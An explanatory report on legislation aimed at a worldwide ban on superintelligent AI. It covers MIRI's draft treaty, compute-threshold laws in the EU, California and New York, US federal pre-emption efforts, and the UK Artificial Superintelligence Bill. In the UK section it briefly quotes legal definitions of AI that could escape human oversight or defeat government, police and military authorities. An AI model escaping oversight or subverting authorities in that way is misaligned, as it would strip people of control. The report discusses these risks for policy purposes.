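# Step-by-step legislation toward a global ban on advanced AI development

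## What a step-by-step route to a ban means

Some campaigners and lawmakers want a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks. Because no treaty banning it is in sight, some of them are pursuing national and regional laws, which they hope will lead step by step to a global ban.

The first steps toward a ban are still bills, proposed in the United States and the United Kingdom (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). More than 70 MPs and peers support the British bill, but the government opposes it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

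When governments discuss AI with one another, they mostly discuss testing. In September 2026, leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want mandatory testing before release and shared reports of serious incidents, and they ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and enable verification, meaning checks on whether others comply. The text contains no ban, and neither the United States nor China signed it. A day later, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026). In November, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI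 and Anthropic, signed the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

A ban in one country would not achieve much by itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if only the United States halted development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They think that even if the United States and China both halted, the next developer would probably catch up in only a couple of years unless someone enforced the halt elsewhere. A national law is therefore a step toward a worldwide ban only if it changes what other countries do.

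### What a law could forbid

The most direct ban would cover superintelligence itself. Article I of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, would bar member states from developing or deploying superintelligence and from letting anyone in their jurisdiction work toward it, as MIRI's *Summary* explains. But nobody can measure a system's abilities before it exists, and prosecution after that would come too late. Drafters therefore also restrict precursors, which are the resources, capabilities or research aims that lead toward superintelligence.

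The precursor that is easiest to count is training compute. To train a model, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers again and again until its output improves, and every adjustment breaks down into simple sums. One addition or multiplication of two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations that go into a model, a quantity in the way that litres of fuel burned on a journey are a quantity. A common rule of thumb puts it at

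training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens the product is about 10²⁴ FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros; later rounds of training come on top. An H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, manages very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. One such chip would need more than 30 years for 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand of them would need about 12 days.

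A developer can do this sum before training starts, which is why compute appeals to lawmakers. A law can set a compute threshold, above which legal duties such as reporting begin, or a compute cap, which no one may exceed. The idea of a worldwide cap goes back at least to the draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Scher and colleagues set their cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than some existing models took to train. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using such models, but no one could lawfully train another at that scale.

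The cap on training compute is only a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows at what scale of training the danger begins, and that better algorithms and data make models trained with the same compute more capable every year. A fixed cap would therefore permit increasingly capable models, so they propose restricting research into algorithms too.

The remaining candidate is automated AI research, also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, which then continue it. The worry is that this feedback loop could take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months or a few years. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, asked every country to halt the development of this capability. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns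 on AI risk. Brakel (2026), the institute's policy director, made a milder demand a few days later in *We must pressure AI companies*. Brakel wants countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe, a demand taken from the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. A statute would have to say where the forbidden activity starts, somewhere between a coding assistant and an automated laboratory. That is hard to define because AI systems already write a substantial part of the code at some of the companies concerned.

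### The ladder of measures

Whatever the law regulates, the usual measures can be ranked by severity. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens when the regulator does nothing.

| Measure | What the developer must do | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Tell an authority about large models and serious incidents | Training and release go ahead |
| Testing duty | Test the model, or let outsiders test it, before release | Release goes ahead after the tests |
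| Licensing | Obtain approval before training or release | The activity stays illegal |
| Moratorium | Stop for a time, with or without an end date | The halt runs until its end date, or until someone lifts it |
| Prohibition | Never start | The activity stays illegal until lawmakers repeal the ban |

Licensing is the biggest step because it prohibits advanced AI development unless a regulator permits it. Moving from there to a moratorium is easier than it looks, since the regulator can refuse every application without any new statute. To do so, it needs a workable definition, a staff and some knowledge of who is training what, all of which a reporting law can supply. This is the basis for the hope of a ratchet, a sequence of rules in which each step makes a stricter one easier and a retreat harder. But this progression is not guaranteed, and a parliament can pass a reporting law and go no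 further for decades.

A country also doesn't have to take the steps one at a time. Aguirre wants both licensing and the halt to self-improvement immediately. Scher and colleagues set rules by the size of the training run, so several steps apply at once. Training below 10²² FLOP would be unrestricted, training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and anything larger would be illegal.

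### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known public demand for the final steps of this route is the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that should not be lifted until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports going ahead.

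Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, but the signatories' political range is more unusual. They include Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The scientists who signed include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, and Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson signed from business. The Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures in the first month, some from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

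The demand's conditions bring it closer to an open-ended moratorium than to a permanent ban. Russell, quoted by Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and as a requirement for adequate safety measures. That is a generous reading, since the demand uses the word "prohibition". It names no body to determine whether scientists agree and no measure of public consent, so whoever turns it into law would have to supply both. The definition of superintelligence also varies. The institute's press release defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the paragraph that introduces the Statement has "essentially all". A system that outperforms everyone at most tasks but fails at a few would meet only the press release's definition.

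The institute published a poll of Americans at the same time, in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, inferred from the 5% that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, because someone can reject the status quo and still want to win the race under better rules. The 64% is the relevant figure, but it comes from an organisation that campaigns for that position.

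### How a treaty comes to bind

If national laws are to lead to a treaty, the process by which a treaty acquires force matters, because a state can stop at several points in that process. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rules.

A state that signs a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but the treaty's duties do not apply to it until it ratifies, which means agreeing to be bound. Governments usually need their legislature's approval to ratify; in the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent. The treaty binds the states that have ratified it only once it enters into force, and each treaty sets its own condition for that. If 60 states signed an AI treaty that required 30 ratifications, it would bind no state until the 30th ratified. It would then bind those 30, and the other signatories would remain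 outside until they ratified.

In an AI treaty, the clause that sets which countries must ratify before it takes effect would be the most delicate. If the drafters require American and Chinese ratification, either country can stop the treaty from taking effect for everyone. If they don't, the treaty may take effect only among states that were never going to build superintelligence.

A state can ratify a treaty without accepting all of it. It may attach a reservation, a declaration that excludes or alters a provision for that state, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation contradicts the treaty's purpose. A reservation for military research would leave an AI ban with little effect. Arms control treaties also commonly allow states to withdraw after a few months' notice, which is about as long as a large training run takes.

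A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not joined it. Article I of MIRI's draft takes a cautious approach to such states. Parties need not enforce the ban on them, but must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to that end. Because treaties bind states, each party must also pass a law that binds its companies and laboratories. Any route to a ban therefore requires national legislation, and the step-by-step route changes the order in which the national laws and the treaty are adopted.

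### How one country's law can move others

A law reaches beyond its country's borders in six main ways. The examples here are invented.

One country's law can give other countries a text to copy. For example, a small country's parliament might spend two years on a definition of automated AI research that engineers and judges can both use, and three neighbours might put the same wording into their own bills within months. Copying would save the neighbours work, but it would not give them a reason to want the law.

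A national law can commit a government to negotiate. For example, a statute could ban the training of superintelligence at home and also require the foreign minister to seek an international agreement and report to parliament every year. If the next government were less keen, it would still have to send the reports or publicly repeal the duty.

A law has more force when it makes market access depend on compliance. If a bloc of 200 million consumers shut out every company that had trained a model above a certain size anywhere in the world, a foreign developer would have to choose between the larger model and the bloc's customers. Aguirre's list includes a demand of this type, to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. This pressure works only on developers who want to sell. A military laboratory has no customers to lose, and a company that keeps its strongest model for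 internal use can hope to avoid detection.

A country may also control an input that others need. For example, the only state that makes a machine essential to chip production could sell it only to countries with the same ban. This is close to the current situation. Miotti (2026) points out in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines for them, and most of the leading designs come from Nvidia. Unlike a model text, such control can move an unwilling government, but it also gives that government a motive to develop its own supply. Miotti also expects better algorithms and smaller hardware to weaken the control within years.

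National bans can also affect reputations abroad. If two countries make the pursuit of superintelligence a crime, a pension fund in another country, where it remains legal, might sell its shares in a developer, and a university there might decline the developer's money. The effect is slow, and strongest on people who care what foreigners think of them.

Finally, a law can include a trigger clause, which delays its effect until other states have adopted the same rule. Suppose three countries each pass a ban that begins when two others have adopted it. If a vote in parliament counts as adoption, all three bans start on the day of the last vote. If only a ban already in force counts, none of the bans ever begins, because each country is waiting for the others. With a trigger clause, no country's developers have to stop while their rivals carry on, but the law restrains nobody until the condition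 is met. Someone must also judge whether a foreign statute really contains the same rule. A treaty's entry-into-force condition has the same effect, with one common text and an agreed count of adoptions.

### Three positions

Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants the United States to first prohibit superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement from there. Some would go straight to a treaty. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* offers sample articles for one, but says that in practice several treaties would probably cover the subject. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* argues that negotiations can begin before anyone has settled the technical details. Others oppose a ban. The British government calls it the wrong approach, and Trump rejects international control of AI altogether.

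## Compute-threshold laws in the European Union, California and New York

Three laws already impose duties on AI developers based on the amount of compute used to train a model, which is the closest current law comes to a first step toward a ban. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set theirs at 10²⁶. Developers that complete the required reports and tests may still train models of any size, and New York's reporting requirement does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

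### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, applies directly in every member state. Most of it covers AI products, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and places the strictest duties on those with "systemic risk". In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a model falls into that category if it has "high impact capabilities", which Article 51 presumes once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

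The presumption mainly determines whether the developer or the European Commission, the EU's executive, has to make the case about a model's systemic risk. A developer above the line may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether the argument holds. The Commission may also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

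A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test or learning that its model will meet it. It must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. These duties add to the ordinary ones for general-purpose models, which include technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

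These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 it can also require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Withdrawal is the strongest of these powers, and it applies to models that people can already buy or download. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model reaches the market, so the Act would largely not cover a company that trained a far more capable model and kept it in its own laboratory. Supporters of a ban worry most about that case. Article 2 also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

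The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without new legislation. It does so by delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient, but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it.

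In 2026 the EU amended the Act for the first time, through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Commission proposed the law in November 2025 and the EU's institutions signed it on 8 July 2026. The law postponed the duties for many high-risk AI products, in some cases until August 2028, but according to the National Law Review it did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. While it delayed those duties, the law also widened the AI Office's enforcement powers, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

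### The list of prohibited practices

Article 5 of the Act bans some AI practices outright, regardless of compute. These include social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and, except for medical or safety reasons, software that infers employees' or pupils' emotions. The Omnibus added bans on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

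Article 112 requires the Commission to assess each year whether the list of prohibitions needs amending and to report to Parliament and the Council. The Commission cannot add a prohibition itself, because that requires a full legislative act. The two prohibitions added in 2026 went through this process in a little under eight months from proposal to signature, which is quick by EU standards.

Campaigners could ask to add superintelligence to the list, but the existing entries would be a poor model because they prohibit selling, supplying or using a system, but not building one. The 2026 additions are a slightly better model. They forbid a provider to market a system whose design or capabilities make the abusive images a foreseeable and reproducible result, even if the provider did not intend them, unless it has reasonable safeguards. A ban on superintelligence would have to go further and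 judge a system before it is built, based on what it might do.

### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, is a milder successor to SB 1047, which the state's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom objected that a rule based on size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025, and SB 53 follows their recommendations. The California State Assembly's analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

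California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer and must publish a report on each new model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions. Most other duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

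A large developer must publish a safety framework, update it every year and follow it. The framework describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The company must also report its assessments of catastrophic risk to the state and protect whistleblowers (ZwillGen, 2025). It reports critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A violation can cost up to $1 million. But each company writes its own framework, so the state can punish it for breaking its commitments but can do little if those commitments are weak.

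New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 under an agreement to amend it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026, replaced the whole article with a new one that left out the ban on deployment.

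New York took most of the new article from California's act. It adopted the 10²⁶ definition and dropped a separate test of $100 million in training costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state also adopted California's revenue test and reduced the maximum penalties. The new maximums are a tenth of the old ones, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. New York also copied the statement of purpose. The declaration that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" appears in both the text published by the New York State Senate and the Californian act, as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025).

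New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules and will keep a public list of large frontier developers. Each developer on the list must file a disclosure statement and pay towards the office's costs. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law, 2026) sets the fine for failing to file at $1,000 a day, which is very little for a company with $500 million in revenue.

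| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, rebuttable | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | None | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Deadline for incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
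| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York had its own version, borrowed from California's text, six months later. The borrowing made New York's law less strict, because the state gave up its conditional ban to match California.

### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which is about the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 2024. The rule of thumb gives

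6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. In the EU, the company that trained it must notify the Commission, test the model and report incidents. In California and New York, the model does not count as a frontier model, and a company that has trained nothing larger has no obligations under either state's act, even if its revenue is $100 billion.

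Training a 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens passes 10²⁵ FLOP after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take nearly 42 trillion tokens, or a model of about 1.1 trillion parameters trained on the same 15 trillion tokens. Ten thousand H100 chips, each performing roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would finish the original run in about six weeks and a 10²⁶ FLOP run in just under four months.

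### Why a fixed number ages

The calculation measures how much computing was done, but legislators care about what the model can do, and the relation between computing and capability keeps changing.

Better algorithms most steadily change the level of ability that a compute threshold corresponds to. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 13 in the 30 months between the EU's adoption of its Act in June 2024 and December 2026. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, would now match one that took 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in June 2024. The older model would exceed California's threshold, but California's law would not cover the newer one because it used less compute.

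As the price of computing falls, more companies can afford to use 10²⁵ FLOP, and the EU's strictest duties spread to models well behind the frontier. If the Commission raises the threshold to spare them, it also exempts new models with the capabilities that first alarmed legislators. A regulator has to raise the threshold over time to cover only the leading models, but lower it to keep a particular capability out of the world. California's legislature partly acknowledged this in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

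Reinforcement learning makes the compute calculation uncertain. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The 6 in the rule of thumb consists of about 2 operations per parameter to run a token through the model and 4 to calculate the adjustment. Attempts require extra compute because the model must generate every token, at 2 operations per parameter, before it can learn from that token.

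If the same 400-billion-parameter model then goes through reinforcement learning, generating 25 trillion tokens of attempts and learning from each token once, the learning adds 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the original 3.6 × 10²⁵. The total is 9.6 × 10²⁵, just under California's threshold of 10²⁶. Generating the attempts takes another 2 × 10²⁵, which raises the total to 1.16 × 10²⁶ and puts the model over the threshold. SB 53 counts computing for reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes both generation and learning, but its definition doesn't say how to calculate the total, and a company near the threshold has an incentive to leave generation out. The EU Act lets the Commission prescribe how to measure and calculate computing.

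The thresholds don't count the compute a model uses when it runs. A model often does much better when it can work on a problem for longer, try several approaches and check its own results. For the model in the example, a quick answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or less than a second on one H100. If its owner lets it produce 10 million tokens on one hard problem, it uses 10,000 times as much compute, or a little over two hours on the same chip. The training compute in both cases is 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can also train a smaller model that stays below the threshold and use more compute each time it runs.

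The EU is better protected against these problems than California and New York are, because the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities, regardless of its training compute. California has no such power. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### From a threshold to a licence or a cap

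To introduce a licence in Europe, legislators would first have to narrow Article 2(8), because a regulator can't license an activity that the law excludes. They would then have to rewrite Article 52 so that developers, who now notify the Commission, had to wait for its approval. To set a cap, they could amend Article 5 to ban training any model above a stated compute threshold. The Commission could not make any of these changes by delegated act. It could lower the existing threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴, the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, but that would only bring more models under the same duty to report and test.

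A European cap on training would also miss most leading developers, since they train their largest models elsewhere. To reach them, the EU would have to make compliance with the cap a condition of access to its market, wherever a developer trains. The Act's existing duties already apply to providers outside the Union that place models on its market.

California's definitions would need less work. The law already defines a frontier developer as someone who has started a training run above 10²⁶ operations, so it applies before the model exists. The legislature could keep that wording and replace "publish a report" with "obtain approval", or with a flat prohibition. But the state has no agency to decide on applications. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and has no staff of model evaluators. New York is closer to having such an agency. Its Department of Financial Services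 already licenses banks and insurers, and the department's new office will have a register, a budget and the power to make rules. The legislature would still have to turn the disclosure statement into an application that the office could refuse. A cap in one state would mostly move large training runs to another.

No legislature passed any of these laws as a step toward a ban. Article 1 of the AI Act lists its purposes as improving the internal market, promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI and protecting against harm. The California and New York laws both state an intent "to create more transparency". The California Legislature's analysis lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project as the sponsors of SB 53, which requires disclosure. Campaigners for a ban can still use what the laws produce, especially a legal definition of a frontier model and a list of who is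 training one.

### Attempts to override the state laws

A federal statute could override, or pre-empt, the California and New York acts. The first serious attempt at pre-emption was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters put in a budget bill in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

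President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court, and it cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act a few days later. Skadden warned in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the act might now face federal opposition.

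An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits and money. Colorado's experience suggests that this pressure can work. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports both the suits and the replacement. Colorado had postponed the law once before the order was issued, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason the state weakened it.

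The main proposal in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *US House lawmakers release draft bill to regulate AI* (Rozen, 2026) reports that their draft of 4 June 2026 would have barred states from passing laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development", while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bar would have lasted three years. The draft was the most threatening text so far for a step-by-step route, because state training licences, compute caps and bans on superintelligence all target model development.

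After seven weeks of consultation, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois bill as the targets. Under that wording, a state could no longer pass another law like SB 53. It could arguably still pass a compute cap, which falls outside those three areas, but a court would have to decide.

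The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that neither state has. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The summary describes this as the only way any federal actor may restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Officials could raise the compute threshold of 10²⁶ by rule, but not lower it.

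On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version with "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Trahan has not released the full text. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will die, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in the new Congress. Democrats are set to hold both chambers (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), but Trump can still veto what they pass. As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

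### One national rule or many

The argument for a single rule is that developers offer the same frontier model in every state, so if each state sets its own conditions, the strictest ones effectively apply in the others, whose voters had no say. If the conditions conflict, a developer may be unable to meet them all. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Some supporters of state laws partly agree. Shen and Lim report in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that Anthropic backed SB 53 early but would prefer consistent federal rules.

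The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which were enacted. It estimated that pre-empting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI across the economy, which has little to do with safety reports from a few frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would leave the states' rules for users of AI in place, so most of the estimated benefit is an argument for a much broader bill.

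Opponents reply that the administration lacks the authority it has been using. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group in Washington, argues that a president has no power to eliminate state laws. The group says the Federal Trade Commission has no such power either. In July the commission proposed a statement that some state AI laws are already "impliedly preempted". This argument doesn't apply to a federal statute, because Congress clearly can pre-empt state laws. The stronger objection to such a statute is that Congress has not yet passed any frontier safety law of its own. The moratorium of 2025 would have removed the states' rules for ten years without replacing them.

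Frontier developers also face less variation among state laws than the count of 131 suggests. New York rewrote its act so that a company complying with California's already meets most of New York's requirements, and the two acts share a threshold, a revenue test and whole sentences. Even so, a federal floor might not satisfy the industry, because states could still set stricter rules and someone would have to judge which state laws are "more protective".

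Campaigners for a ban have reasons to want either a federal floor, which states could exceed, or a federal law that overrides state laws. A floor would let a state legislature try a licence or a cap while Congress hesitated. But the Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so foreign governments need to hear from the federal government what the United States will do about superintelligence. A federal act with a working regulator and a power to suspend training would help more in treaty talks than several state laws, provided that Congress left room to go further.

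## The United Kingdom's Artificial Superintelligence Bill

The Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which a Labour MP introduced in the House of Commons in September 2026, would make it a crime to develop superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the draft it is based on and, in *UK ASI Draft Bill*, calls a domestic ban a first step toward an international agreement. Unlike the laws in the EU, California and New York, ControlAI's draft bans development outright and sets no compute threshold.

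### From campaign to bill

ControlAI spent about a year recruiting British legislators before it had a bill to offer them. California Insider reported that more than 100 supported its campaign by December 2025, including Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary. ControlAI also works with legislators in other countries, including Canada.

Peers raised the campaign's demands in the House of Lords in January 2026. On 8 January a peer urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and then to champion an international agreement, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate on an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support.

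Alex Sobel, the Labour and Co-operative MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, first proposed a measure narrower than a ban. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the proposal, which the group worked on with Sobel and which more than ten MPs from several parties supported. It would have amended the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. The amendment defined superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", and ControlAI hoped this would be the term's first definition in law. The Commons took the bill's remaining stages on 16 June, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Decisions in House of Commons (2026)*. In November, the government announced a further amendment to the bill, promising to review whether the new cyber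 rules should cover government services.

ControlAI drafted a law for the full ban with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. It published the proposal on 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The next day Sobel asked the Commons for leave to bring in a bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. The House gave leave, which allows the MP to present a bill but does not commit anyone to vote for it later.

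ControlAI's draft and the bill before Parliament are separate documents with slightly different names. ControlAI called its draft the Artificial Superintelligence *Security* Bill. According to Parallel Parliament, an MP who uses the Ten Minute Rule has to supply a title and a summary, but may not have tabled a full text. The law firm Pinsent Masons treats the two as one bill in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. They share a purpose, but Sobel could table different wording. The clauses discussed below are ControlAI's.

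On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. Stan lists 15 former ministers among the signatories, along with Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, Labour's John McDonnell, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. Sobel has said that ControlAI's coalition includes more than 125 parliamentarians, but that coalition supports "binding regulations on the most powerful AI", a looser demand than a ban.

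The bill's next stage was its second reading, the first debate on whether the House accepts a bill in principle. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed it twelfth of 28 bills for Friday 13 November, a day when the Commons would normally sit for about five hours and get through one or two. A bill that MPs do not reach can advance only if nobody objects, and the government already opposed this one. The debate does not appear to have taken place. Sobel's bill was not among the 28 listed for 4 December, the next date for which UK Parliament published a long list of such bills. Unless the government changes its mind, the bill will almost certainly lapse when the parliamentary session ends.

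### What counts as superintelligence

Clause 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or otherwise defeat the human authorities. Those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

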